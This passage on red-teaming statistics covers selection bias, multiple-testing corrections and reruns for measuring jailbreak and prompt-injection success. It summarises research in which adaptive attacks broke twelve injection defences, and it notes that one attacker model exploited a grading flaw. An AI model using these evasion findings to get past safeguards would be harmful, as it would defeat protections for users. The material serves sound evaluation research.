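Selecting the strongest attack raises the reported success rate, while selecting the version that appears safest lowers it. Suppose a red team tries twenty strategies on each of ten versions, and the developer releases the version whose highest measured success rate is lowest. If all 200 true rates are 20% and the errors are independent, the reported rate averages about 24.5%. This is about 4.5 points too high, compared with 7.5 points from selecting the strongest of twenty strategies alone.

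Public rankings of AI models show how large such biases are in practice. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, point out that among equally good models, those ranked near the top tend to have scores that are too high and those near the bottom tend to have scores that are too low. They estimated that the top score was inflated by between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points on 14 benchmarks, mostly of coding, customer service and answer quality. The inflation was 0.9 points on the programming test SWE-bench Verified, where seven of the 13 increases in the top score in 2025 were smaller than that. As a check, they ranked the models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them again on the other half. The top model's first score was off by an average of 2.4 points, partly because half a benchmark gives noisier scores than a whole one.

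### Private versions on a public leaderboard

Those estimates cover only the ranked entries. Developers may have tested other versions that they never published. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented this on Chatbot Arena, a website that rates models by having users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The ratings measure user preference, not safety, but a supplier could also run a safety test on several versions without publishing all the results.

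Singh and colleagues sampled comparisons on the site from January to March 2025 and identified 27 private versions from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. Meta had another 16 on the site's leaderboard for image tasks, for a total of 43. Suppliers could see the private ratings and did not have to publish them.

The effect on the published ratings is less certain. Singh and colleagues simulated a supplier that tests many versions and keeps the best. They report a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in a summary, but about 50 points from twenty in the main text. They also submitted two identical copies of one model, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Each rating had a margin of error of roughly 21 points. If these are 95% margins, the 17-point gap is about 1.1 standard errors, which could easily be due to chance.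 Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

The site's operator, now called Arena, replied that testing 50 versions would raise the best rating by only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this gain would fade as new users voted. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena argues that the simulation mixed up gains from real differences between versions with gains from chance. In Arena's view, only the gain from chance is an error in the rating, because picking a version that is really better gives users a better model, and helping developers do so is part of a benchmark's job.

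That distinction is correct, and it makes the simulated gain a poor estimate of the bias. But the bias from chance also depends on how many votes each version receives. Arena's figure of 11 points implies a standard error of about 5. With that error, the best of 27 identical versions would be overrated by about 10 points on average, or by about 22 with the larger error in the test of identical copies. Nobody outside Meta and Arena can work out the actual figure, because the private ratings remain unpublished.

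Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every rating and to limit how many versions a supplier can test at once, for example to three. Several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Arena says that any supplier may test several versions, and it publishes ratings only for models that the public can use. Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), Arena labels a privately tested model's rating "preliminary" until enough people have voted after the model's release. These new votes remove the bias completely only if the earlier votes no longer count. If a rating combined 3,000 votes from before the release with 2,000 from after it, about 60% of the bias would remain.

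### When one scorer chooses and grades

Some systems generate several responses to each request and return the one that a safety scorer rates best. If a developer then uses the same scorer to measure how often the system gives harmful responses, the measured rate will be too low, because some of the responses selected for their high ratings are harmful ones that the scorer wrongly rated as safe.

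Suppose that an attack makes 90% of a model's responses harmful, and that the scorer approves every harmless response but also mistakenly approves one harmful response in ten. Then 10% of all responses are harmless and approved, and 9% are harmful and approved. The system generates 16 independent responses and returns an approved one if there is any. The scorer rejects all 16 only about 3% of the time, so the attack's measured success rate is 3%. But almost half of the approved responses are harmful, and the true rate is 49%.

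The selection did make the system safer, since the true rate fell from 90% to 49%. Generating more responses would push the measured rate toward zero, but the true rate would never fall below 47%.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured this effect on programming problems, where hidden tests can check whether an answer is right. A small Qwen3 model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems and judged its own work. With one program per problem, the judge's pass rate was 20 percentage points higher than the true rate. When the judge chose the best of 16, the gap grew to 59 points, while the share of programs that passed the hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%. A larger judge from the same family still had a gap of 38 points.

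Zhou reduced the larger judge's gap to 23 points by having it write its own solution before it looked at the program. The same step made the small judge slightly worse, because most of its solutions were wrong. The method needs questions with checkable answers, so it is hard to apply to judging whether a response is harmful.

Research on safety methods faces the same problem. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) studies systems that search among sampled responses with an imperfect safety filter. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) reports a "safety rate", the share of responses whose harm score from a learned model stays within a set budget. Such a rate measures how often a method's responses pass the learned model's test. To measure how often the responses are actually harmful, a developer needs a judge that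 was not used to select them, preferably one that makes different mistakes from that model.

### Attacks that were missing from the test

A defence can also look safe because the red team did not try the attacks that would break it. This error is not due to chance. Suppose an attacker could break a defence on 90% of goals, but the red team tries only twenty weak strategies, each with a true success rate of 5%. On 100 goals, the highest measured success rate will be about 9%. Selecting the highest rate adds about 4 points, but the result is still 81 points below what the attacker could achieve.

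Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations, tested how often this happens. They argue that researchers usually evaluate a defence with a fixed list of old attacks or a general attack program not adapted to it. An adaptive attack takes the defence into account. It proposes an input, scores the result, and uses the promising attempts to write new ones. Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of adaptive attack, with inputs proposed by gradient calculations, reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search by a language model, or people in a competition with more than 500 participants.

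They attacked 12 defences. Seven of them work outside an AI agent's main model to protect the agent against prompt injection. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are filters that look for injected instructions. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and checks whether it takes the same actions. The table shows the share of test scenarios in which an attack succeeded when the agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The search could make up to 800 attempts per scenario, and the last column gives the median number it needed when it succeeded.

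| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 |

The other five defences did no better. MetaSecAlign is a model trained to resist injections. Its developers had reported that fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but reinforcement learning got past it and made the model perform the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about the same as without a defence. Reinforcement learning succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, two other methods that train the model itself.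 It succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, which adds a protective prompt, and the gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time.

Taking the best of several attack families could have inflated these rates only slightly. Nasr and colleagues chose the family they expected to work best against each defence, instead of running them all and keeping the highest result. RPO is the only defence with rates from two automated families. If both families had a true success rate of 97% and were tested on 80 goals, reporting the higher result would add about one percentage point on average. Nasr and colleagues also checked every successful attack by hand, after one attacker model learned to get a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

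The number of attempts and the choice of results matter more. A fixed attack gets one try per scenario and the search gets up to 800, so part of the difference comes from repetition, although most successes took far fewer tries. The choice of model also matters. On GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios without a defence and 47% with spotlighting, a drop of almost four standard errors if the scenarios are independent. This drop is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that prompt-based defences add no robustness, though Nasr and colleagues expect a larger search to break GPT-5 Mini too. They also left out defences that have the agent plan its actions before it reads any untrusted text, because the attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. The 12 broken defences are therefore not a random sample of all defences.

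None of this could explain a rise from near zero to 90%. For most of these defences, the low rates in the original papers reflect the weakness of the attacks more than the strength of the defence.

The human competition shows how much a supplier could gain by choosing a favourable measure. In the challenge with MELON, between 0.0% and 2.4% of submissions succeeded, depending on the model. Yet of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, at least one participant succeeded in all of them, while the search succeeded in 69%.

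### What a result of no successes supports

Red teams sometimes report that no attack succeeded. This doesn't prove that the true success rate is zero, but it does put a limit on it. The 95% upper bound is the true success rate at which *n* independent attempts would all fail 5% of the time:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If none of 300 attempts succeeds, the upper bound on the true success rate is about 1%. At any higher rate, the chance of seeing no successes would be less than one in twenty. For 520 attempts, the size of the widely used AdvBench set of harmful requests, Kaur gives a bound of 0.57%.

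The bound holds only if the developer chose the version before the test. If ten versions each have a true rate of 1%, there is a 40% chance that at least one will show no successes in 300 attempts. The bound also covers only successes that the judge can detect. If the judge misses a quarter of them, the bound rises from 1% to about 1.3%.

Kaur also calculates how much a clean result should change someone's mind. If a reader is unsure whether a model's rate of harmful responses is 1% or 0.5%, a clean result on 520 prompts divides the odds of the higher rate by about 14. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result divides those odds by only about 1.3. Dividing the odds by 10 takes 458 prompts in the first case and 4,602 in the second. For a harm that occurs once in 100,000 responses, it takes about 460,000 prompts, more than the 100,000 that Kaur treats as the practical limit.

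Kaur concludes that clean results are useful evidence about common failures but not about rare ones, and that a clean result can outweigh a single observed failure. At a failure rate of 1%, the clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence. The single failure also favors the safer hypothesis in this case, because a model with a 1% failure rate would average about five failures in 520 prompts.

These calculations assume independent prompts, but many test sets consist of variations on a few templates. If 300 prompts come from 30 templates with ten variations each, and responses within a template have a correlation of 0.1, the set carries about as much information as 158 independent prompts, which raises the upper bound to nearly 2%. A clean result also puts an upper bound on the failure rate in ordinary use only if the test prompts resemble what real users and attackers send.

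Prompts in adaptive red teaming are much less independent. Kaur warns that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last response, has run one trial, not a hundred. Repeating the trial means starting a new campaign with a different person or random seed. If one campaign fails, the 95% upper bound on the probability that such a campaign succeeds is 95%. After three independent failures, it is still 63%. A developer who counted 300 failed prompts from a single campaign as 300 trials would claim a bound of 1%.

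A failed campaign can still be strong evidence of safety if it would probably have succeeded against an unsafe model. In Kaur's illustration, a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, so one failure divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. A clean result on about 4,400 fixed prompts provides the same amount of evidence for distinguishing between rates of unsafe responses of 0.1% and 0.05%. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, one failure reduces the odds by only a third.

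A red team can estimate how often a campaign succeeds against unsafe models by running it on a model known to have the weakness. Kaur finds that laboratories often build such models but almost never publish the results. Without them, readers cannot tell whether an attack failed because the defence was strong or the attack was weak.

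## Testing many strategies at once: family-wise and false-discovery corrections

A red team that tries many strategies often wants to say which work better than a baseline, such as sending each harmful request unmodified. If it compares twenty strategies with the baseline, at least one may come out ahead by luck. Corrections for multiple testing limit how often this leads to a false claim, but they do not remove the upward bias in the best-scoring strategy's measured success rate.

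### Two error rates for two kinds of claim

Each comparison starts from the null hypothesis that the strategy's true success rate is no higher than the baseline's. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as high as the measured one if the strategy is only as good as the baseline. Suppose the team knows the baseline rate is 20%. A strategy that succeeds on 28 of 100 goals has a p-value of 3.4%, and one that succeeds on 27 has a p-value of 5.6%. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if its p-value is 5% or less, so only the first strategy would count as a finding.

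A finding is false if the strategy is actually no better than the baseline. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false finding across all the tests. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of reported findings that are false, where a report with no findings counts as zero. If a team reports ten effective strategies and one of them is no better than the baseline, it has made a family-wise error, but only 10% of its findings are false.

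Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, explained when each rate is appropriate. The family-wise rate matters when several new treatments are compared with a standard one and doctors will choose just one of those that beat it. A report that highlights its strongest attack is in the same position, because its conclusion depends on a single finding that the attack beats the baseline. The FDR suits screening, such as testing many chemicals as possible drugs, where a later phase will eliminate a few false leads. A red team that gives developers a list of attacks to investigate is also screening, and it claims that most of the strategies on the list beat the baseline.

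A false discovery rate (FDR) applies to the whole list, not to the items a summary picks from it. Suppose a list has twenty findings: eighteen variations on a well-known jailbreak and two surprising results. If both surprising results are false, only 10% of the list is wrong, but that 10% includes everything readers will find new.

Red-team papers often make no correction. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compares seven models in all 21 possible pairs and reports 14 significant differences, uncorrected because the evaluation is exploratory. If the models were equally robust, about one of the 21 pairs would differ significantly by chance. Chance cannot explain all 14 differences, though it might explain the weakest. Two of them have p-values below 0.1% and would remain significant after a strict correction. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an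 audit of jailbreak defences, also makes no correction across 30 success rates for single-turn attacks. It prints the rates above the baseline in bold and calls the bolding purely descriptive. That caution is necessary, since about half of the rates would be above the baseline even if none of the true rates differed from it.

### Three corrections on five p-values

Suppose a team tests five strategies and sorts their p-values from smallest to largest. Four are below 5%, so without a correction the team would report four findings. The table shows the threshold for each p-value under three corrections, all at the 5% level:

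| Strategy | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| B | 1.2% | 1% | 1.25% | 2% |
| C | 1.9% | 1% | 1.67% | 3% |
| D | 4.5% | 1% | 2.5% | 4% |
| E | 30% | 1% | 5% | 5% |
| Findings | | A | A, B | A, B, C |

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With five tests, the threshold becomes 1%, and only A passes. The correction works because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. Five tests with a 1% chance of a false finding each therefore have at most a 5% chance of producing any, however strongly their results are correlated.

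Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, showed that the threshold can rise after each finding. The team compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by five. If it passes, the team compares the next with 5% divided by four, and so on until one fails. A passes at 1%, B passes at 1.25%, and C fails at 1.67%, so the team stops and D and E fail too.

Holm's procedure still keeps the chance of any false finding to at most 5%. Suppose three of the five strategies are really no better than the baseline. By Bonferroni's reasoning, there is at most a 5% chance that any of the three has a p-value of 5%/3 or less. If none does, Holm's procedure cannot count any of them as a finding, because when the team reaches the first of the three, at most two other strategies can have passed, so the threshold is still no higher than 5%/3.

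Holm's procedure detects every effect that Bonferroni detects and sometimes more. Holm recommended it as a replacement wherever researchers use Bonferroni. The gain is largest when several effects are obvious. In one of his examples, four of ten effects are zero, four are huge and two are moderate. Bonferroni detects both moderate effects 43.9% of the time, while Holm's procedure detects both 56.5% of the time.

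The Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure controls the FDR instead. The team ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, and the threshold for each is its rank multiplied by 5% and divided by the number of tests. The team then starts from the largest p-value and works down until one meets its threshold. That strategy and all those with smaller p-values count as findings. Here E and D fail and C meets its threshold of 3%, so the findings are A, B and C. If B had a p-value of 2.5% and C one of 2.8%, B would miss its own threshold of 2% but still count, because C would meet its threshold.

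The thresholds rise with rank because a longer list can contain more false findings while their share stays the same. Five tests at a threshold of 3% produce at most 0.15 false findings on average, which is 5% of a list of three findings.

Benjamini and Hochberg applied their method to a trial of two heart attack treatments that had compared 15 outcomes. The p-value for a reduction in deaths was 0.95%. The Bonferroni correction required a p-value of at most 0.33%, which left only three findings, on allergic reactions and bleeding. Their method required the fourth-smallest p-value to be at most 1.33%, so the reduction in deaths became a fourth finding, and they concluded that the data supported it. However, a reader who cares only about deaths is relying on one item from the list, and by their own reasoning such a claim calls for controlling the family-wise error rate.

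BH is also somewhat stricter than it needs to be. Its actual FDR is at most the chosen level multiplied by the share of strategies that are no better than the baseline, so if half of them truly beat the baseline, BH at 5% has an FDR of at most 2.5%. *A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure* (Goeman, 2026) introduced a version that uses some of this slack and helps most when many strategies are effective. *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) had called the possibility of such an improvement an important open problem.

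### Twenty strategies against a 20% baseline

In the running example, all twenty strategies have a true success rate of 20%. If the baseline rate is also 20%, any statistically significant improvement over it is a false positive. Without a correction, a strategy needs at least 28 successes in 100 to be significant, and each has a 3.4% chance of reaching that threshold. If the tests are independent, the probability that at least one strategy reaches it is 1 − (1 − 0.034)²⁰, or about 50%, and the team could then announce a significant attack that is no better than the baseline.

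The Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold for each p-value to 0.25%, so a strategy now needs at least 33 successes to count as significant. The chance of a false finding falls to about 3%. It is below 5% because successes come in whole numbers, and 32 successes have a p-value of 0.31%, slightly above the threshold.

Correcting for multiple tests reduces power, the probability of detecting a real difference. A strategy with a true success rate of 30%, tested on 100 goals, has about a 70% chance of reaching the uncorrected threshold of 28 successes but only about a 29% chance of reaching the corrected threshold of 33. Testing each strategy on about 200 goals would restore most of the lost power.

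BH misses fewer effective strategies than Bonferroni or Holm. If ten of the twenty strategies have a true rate of 30%, the other ten have 20%, and the results are independent, BH detects about five of the ten effective strategies on average, while Bonferroni detects about three. Holm's procedure detects hardly more than Bonferroni, because its threshold rises only as strategies pass, and few do.

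These figures assume that the team counts all its tests. If it tested 800 versions, including wordings it discarded, Bonferroni would require 37 successes, and a version with a true success rate of 30% would reach that only about 8% of the time. Correcting for only the twenty strategies in the report would preserve more power, but Bonferroni's limit on the family-wise error rate would no longer be guaranteed.

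The figures also depend on the team knowing the baseline exactly. If it measures the baseline on another 100 goals, the power to detect a true 30% falls to about 50% without a correction and 12% with Bonferroni. A baseline measured too low by chance would also make all twenty strategies look better at once. The Bonferroni and Holm corrections allow for this because neither requires independent tests. More specialized methods gain some power by using the shared baseline, but Holm found the gain modest. With nine treatments, one control and four observations of each, the strongest treatment needed a test statistic of 2.71 with his procedure and 2.54 with the specialized one.

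### Why a correction does not fix the winner's rate

A correction determines which strategies a team can call effective, but it doesn't change their measured success rates. If the winner in the running example scores 28%, a team that uses Bonferroni will not claim that the strategy beats the baseline. The team's report may still give 28% as the strongest attack's success rate, which is 8 points too high.

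The correction can increase the overstatement in the measured rates of strategies that pass. With Bonferroni, a strategy needs a measured rate of at least 33% to be significant, so one with a true rate of 30% can pass only when its measured rate is too high. When it does pass, its measured rate averages 35.5%, an overstatement of 5.5 points. With the uncorrected threshold of 28 successes, the average would be 32.2%, an overstatement of 2.2 points. Strategies with a true rate of 20% that pass the Bonferroni test by luck have measured rates averaging about 34%.

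The measured rates are still right on average if the report includes the strategies that failed the test. But readers pay most attention to significant results, and many reports describe only those.

van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, proved that this happens whenever an estimate is unbiased and has normally distributed errors. Among results that pass a significance threshold, the average overstatement grows as the threshold becomes stricter. In proportion to the true effect, it also grows as power falls, and they name corrections for multiple comparisons as one cause of low power. Simulations in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* show how large it can be. Significant results overstated the true difference by a factor of about 1.4 when the power was 46% and 1.8 when it was 22%.

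Brain imaging has the same problem on a larger scale, because researchers test thousands of brain locations on a small number of people. Cremers, Wager and Yarkoni (2017), in *The relation between statistical power and inference in fMRI*, simulated brain activity with weak correlations, between 0.05 and 0.14, to a personality trait. With 30 people and a significance threshold of p < 0.01, a measured correlation had to reach about 0.46 to count as significant, more than three times the strongest true correlation. Every significant correlation was therefore a gross overestimate, even where the effect was real.

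A strict threshold is still useful because a strategy that passes it is more likely to be truly effective. To estimate how effective the strategy is, the team needs another method, such as shrinkage or the simultaneous intervals that Sood (2024) describes in *Selective inference is easier with p-values*.

### E-values and the e-BH procedure

Benjamini and Hochberg proved that their procedure (BH) controls the false discovery rate when the tests are independent. According to the survey *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), it also does so under one form of positive dependence. Strategies tried on the same goals usually have positively correlated errors, so BH is probably reasonable for a fixed list of strategies. The dependence is harder to describe when a team uses each result to choose what to try next and gives promising strategies more attempts.

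A different measure of evidence, the e-value, avoids the problem. An e-value is a nonnegative quantity that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Higher e-values are stronger evidence against the null hypothesis, the reverse of p-values.

An e-value can be thought of as the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the null hypothesis at fair odds. If the null hypothesis is true, the gambler will have at most $1 on average. The chance of ending with $20 or more is then at most one in twenty, since otherwise the average would exceed $1. An e-value of 20 is therefore at least as strong as a p-value of 5%.

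Suppose the gambler suspects that a strategy has a success rate of 30% rather than 20%. One suitable bet multiplies the gambler's money by 30/20, or 1.5, after each success and by 70/80, or 0.875, after each failure. If the true rate is 20%, the average multiplier is:

0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.875 = 1

After 100 attempts, the gambler has $5.70 with 28 successes, about $29 with 31, and about $84 with 33. A single test therefore needs 31 successes for significance at the 5% level with this e-value, compared with 28 for a p-value. Wang and Ramdas (2020) acknowledge in *False discovery rate control with e-values* that p-values often give more power when their assumptions hold.

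In return, the gambler may stop at any time. Each bet is fair whatever happened before, so the average remains at most $1 even if the gambler uses the results to decide when to stop. A red team can therefore stop when an attack looks strong, or continue with another batch of attempts, and the e-value is still valid. Such a decision would still inflate the measured success rate.

Wang and Ramdas adapted BH to e-values and called the result e-BH. With *K* hypotheses and a target FDR of α, the team sorts the e-values from largest to smallest and finds the largest *k* for which:

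*k*-th largest e-value ≥ *K* / (α × *k*)

The *k* hypotheses with the largest e-values then count as findings. For twenty strategies and a target of 5%, a single finding must have an e-value of at least 400, two findings at least 200 each, and five at least 80 each. With the gambler's bet above, a single finding would require 36 successes in 100, three more than with Bonferroni.

The e-BH procedure controls the FDR under any dependence between the tests, and *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) goes through the proof. If a report has *R* findings, each false one adds 1/*R* to the share of false findings. But every finding has an e-value *e* of at least *K*/(α*R*), so 1/*R* is at most α*e*/*K*. Adding this up over all the strategies that are no better than the baseline gives:

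share of false findings ≤ (α/*K*) × (sum of those strategies' e-values)

Each of these e-values averages at most 1, and there are at most *K* of them, so the expected share is at most α. This holds even when the e-values depend on one another, because the proof uses only averages, and the average of a sum always equals the sum of the averages.

Teams that have only p-values can convert them to e-values. One formula is *κ* × *p*^(*κ* − 1), with *κ* between 0 and 1 and fixed in advance. With *κ* = 0.5, the p-value for 33 successes becomes an e-value of about 13, far below the $84 from betting directly. Wang and Ramdas therefore expect e-BH with converted p-values to make fewer discoveries than ordinary BH. *Bringing closure to FDR control* (Xu, Fischer and Ramdas, 2025) gives a version of e-BH that usually makes more discoveries with the same guarantee, which can recover some of the lost power.

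### DISCO and the search for patterns of behaviour

In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) used e-BH to check AI systems' claimed discoveries about other models. They study patterns of behaviour, such as whether a model asked to summarize a famous novel writes more than 100 words in more than 20% of its responses. They contrast this with jailbreaking and much other red teaming, which look for individual failures. A single genuine jailbreak proves that a failure is possible without any such test. But the claim that a strategy succeeds on more than 20% of goals is about a rate, so the same methods could apply to it.

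Madras and colleagues first tested five existing methods in which a language model looks for patterns and judges for itself which are real. The simplest method is to ask the target model to describe its own behaviour. The others send it test prompts, and the most elaborate is an agent that keeps a research log and uses it to choose its next prompts. The five tasks included finding dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English, and prompts for which an image generator mostly draws right-handed people. The researchers then checked each reported pattern with 100 new queries.

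The methods had false discovery rates of 0.4 to 0.95, with rates on individual tasks ranging from 0.08 to 1.00. On the text tasks, asking the model about itself produced an average of 7.5 patterns per run, of which about one passed the check. These results show that a language model's own judgment can be a poor test of whether a pattern is real. However, the methods search for patterns in ordinary behaviour, so the figures do not show how many published jailbreak strategies are ineffective.

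In a second experiment, Madras and colleagues gave each method half of its queries to find patterns and used the other half to test them. They converted the resulting p-values to e-values and applied e-BH with a target FDR of 0.1. This brought the average false discovery rates for the five methods to at most 0.02 on text tasks and between 0.07 and 0.19 on image tasks. The researchers suggest that the rates above 0.1 may come from patterns that the models described too vaguely to test properly.

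The correction reduced true discoveries by 36% on average for the same total number of queries. Goeman and Solari (2022), in *On Selecting and Conditioning in Multiple Testing and Selective Inference*, point out that for any method that uses part of the data to choose hypotheses and the rest to test them, some method defined on the full set of hypotheses is at least as powerful. This result is hard to use here because the language model generates its hypotheses as it goes, so nobody can list them all beforehand.

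e-BH also loses power because it needs the number of hypotheses, *K*, in advance. If *K* depends on the results, the proof no longer works, because *K* and the e-values may be correlated. A team can instead set a maximum, but a high maximum reduces power. If the team allows for 100 hypotheses and tests only 25, every e-value must be four times as high as it would need to be with the correct number.

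Madras and colleagues designed DISCO (Discovery through Iterative Search with Coarsened e-processes) so that the final threshold can depend on the number of hypotheses the search actually tests. In each round, a language model proposes a new hypothesis or returns to an earlier one. The system sends the target model a batch of new queries, converts the test result to an e-value and multiplies that hypothesis's running product by it. When the queries run out, DISCO applies e-BH using the number of hypotheses tested.

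The guarantee depends on four assumptions:

- Testing of a hypothesis ends when its e-value reaches a fixed ceiling or after a fixed number of rounds. In the experiments these limits were 50 and three.
- The model that chooses what to test next sees only which broad range each e-value falls in, and never the target's responses.
- The p-values of false hypotheses follow a known distribution.
- Each response depends only on the current query, so the target must not change or remember earlier queries.

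Together these limit how much the results can influence the number of hypotheses. The FDR is then at most:

α × *E* + *K*max × *P*

Here *E* is the highest average e-value, over the permitted numbers of rounds, of a false hypothesis that has stayed below the ceiling. *P* is the probability that a false hypothesis ever reaches the ceiling, and *K*max is the largest number of hypotheses the search could test. With typical settings and a target of 0.05, the bound was between 0.046 and 0.11. If the bound is too high, running e-BH at a stricter level can compensate. The experiments used a tighter bound calculated after each run, which Madras and colleagues expect to hold about 97% of the time.

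DISCO found an average of 7.1 true patterns per run on text tasks and 6.9 on image tasks. A similar search that fixed the maximum number of hypotheses in advance found 4.4 and 4.1. Both had average false discovery rates of 0.01 or less. Adapting to the number of hypotheses probably explains much of the gain, but DISCO also used a more powerful "boosted" form of e-BH, while the proof for the other search covers only the basic form.

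A simpler rule, which counts a pattern as real once its e-value reaches 10 and doesn't correct for the number of hypotheses, did almost as well. It found an average of 7.9 true patterns on text tasks and 5.9 on image tasks, also with a false discovery rate of 0.01. But the same kind of rule exceeded its target in a separate simulation where real patterns were rare. On average, a threshold of 10 lets through at most a tenth of the false hypotheses. If 50 of 100 hypotheses are true and the search finds them all, up to five false ones could also pass, making up 9% of the list. If only five are true, up to 9.5 false ones could pass, and most of the list could be wrong. A red team testing a well-defended system is closer to the second case, because few of its strategies are likely to work.

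DISCO's assumptions would also restrict how a red team works. Attackers normally read a refusal and rewrite the prompt, but DISCO's selector has no access to the responses. If the team rewrites a hypothesis, it has to start testing again with new queries. The defended system would have to stay the same throughout, with no bans or updates in response to the attacks. Madras and colleagues leave open whether a similar guarantee is possible when a team reuses data or modifies its hypotheses along the way.

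## Running the winner again on fresh data

The most direct way to remove the luck from a winning strategy's success rate is to measure it again. The team picks its strongest strategy from the first round, freezes it, and runs it on fresh data, meaning attempts that played no part in choosing or refining it. The team replaces the old rate with the new one.

The old rate is biased because the luck that raised it also helped the strategy get chosen. The choice can't depend on attempts that the team has not made yet, so whichever strategy it chooses, those attempts average out to that strategy's true rate:

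average fresh rate, given that the team chose *s* = true rate of *s*

The ordinary standard error and confidence interval also apply to the fresh data. Suppose the team in the running example runs its 28% winner on 400 new goals and succeeds on 84. The fresh success rate is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of 17% to 25%. The calculation does not use the number of strategies tested in the first round, so the result is valid even if the team has lost count of the versions it discarded. Testing whether the winner beats a baseline needs no correction for multiple comparisons either, because only one comparison remains.

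The second success rate will probably be lower. If all twenty strategies are equally good and the winner is tested on another 100 goals, its new rate is a twenty-first draw from the same distribution. Ignoring ties, it has a 1 in 21 chance of exceeding the highest of the first twenty.

The team has to freeze everything that affects the result, including the settings, the number of attempts and the judge. When one model rewrites prompts for another, the prompts differ from goal to goal, so the team freezes the procedure that produces them. It also has to set the number of fresh attempts beforehand and publish the result whatever it is. Pooling the two rounds would bring back part of the bias. If the winner scores 28% on the first 100 goals and 20% on the next 100, the pooled rate of 24% still includes half of the luck from the first round.

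### What a rerun changes

A rerun can use new responses, new goals, a new judge or a new system, and each removes different errors:

| What is new | What it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Responses to the same goals | Luck in the model's responses | Luck in the list of goals, tailoring to those goals, the judge's errors |
| Goals | Luck in the responses and the list, tailoring to the old goals | The judge's errors |
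| Judge, on the old responses | Mistakes specific to the old judge | Luck in the responses and the list, tailoring to the goals |
| System | Nothing that can be separated out | A mixture of luck and real differences between the systems |

Collecting new responses to the same goals can preserve much of the luck in the winner's score. Suppose each strategy works on only half of all possible goals, a different half for each strategy, and succeeds on those 40% of the time, so its true rate is 20%. About a quarter of the chance error then comes from which goals are on the list, so the winner's average excess of 7.5 points over its true rate would shrink to about 1.9 on a repeat. If each strategy instead works on a quarter of all goals and succeeds on those 80% of the time, about 5.6 points would remain. At temperature 0, a repeat would reproduce nearly the whole excess.

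New goals remove this error if they come from the same population as the old ones. The team can ensure this most simply by dividing the list at random before red teaming starts and keeping one part unused until the rerun. Goals written afterwards may be easier or harder, and reworded old goals are too similar to count as new. New goals will not reveal that a strategy won by confusing the judge. Detecting that requires a different judge or human review.

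Testing the winning attack on a different model does not show how much of its original score was luck, because success rates also vary between models. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) ran 30 published attacks on ten models with the same goals and the same judge. One attack never succeeded against GPT-OSS-120B but succeeded on 94% of goals against GPT-5.1 and 100% against Qwen3-14B. If a strategy scores 28% on one model and 10% on another, the drop could be luck, a real difference between the models, or both.

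### Attacks tested on held-out tasks

CAISI tested agent hijacking in AgentDojo's simulated workplaces, using agents that ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each scenario combines a legitimate user task with an injection task, the harmful action that an attacker wants the agent to carry out. The red team developed its attacks on a random subset of the user tasks in one environment, Workspace, and then measured them on user tasks it had held out. None of the rise in success rate from 11% to 81% can therefore come from tailoring the attacks to the user tasks in the first subset.

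The test tasks may not have been fully separate from those used to develop the attacks. CAISI describes holding out user tasks but not injection tasks, so the new attacks may have suited the harmful actions the team had practised on. It also does not report how many new attacks it ran on the held-out tasks. If it ran several and quoted the highest rate, it made a second selection, but this could explain only a small part of the rise. The best of twenty equally good attacks, each tested on 100 independent scenarios, would gain about 8 points by luck, while CAISI measured a rise of 70.

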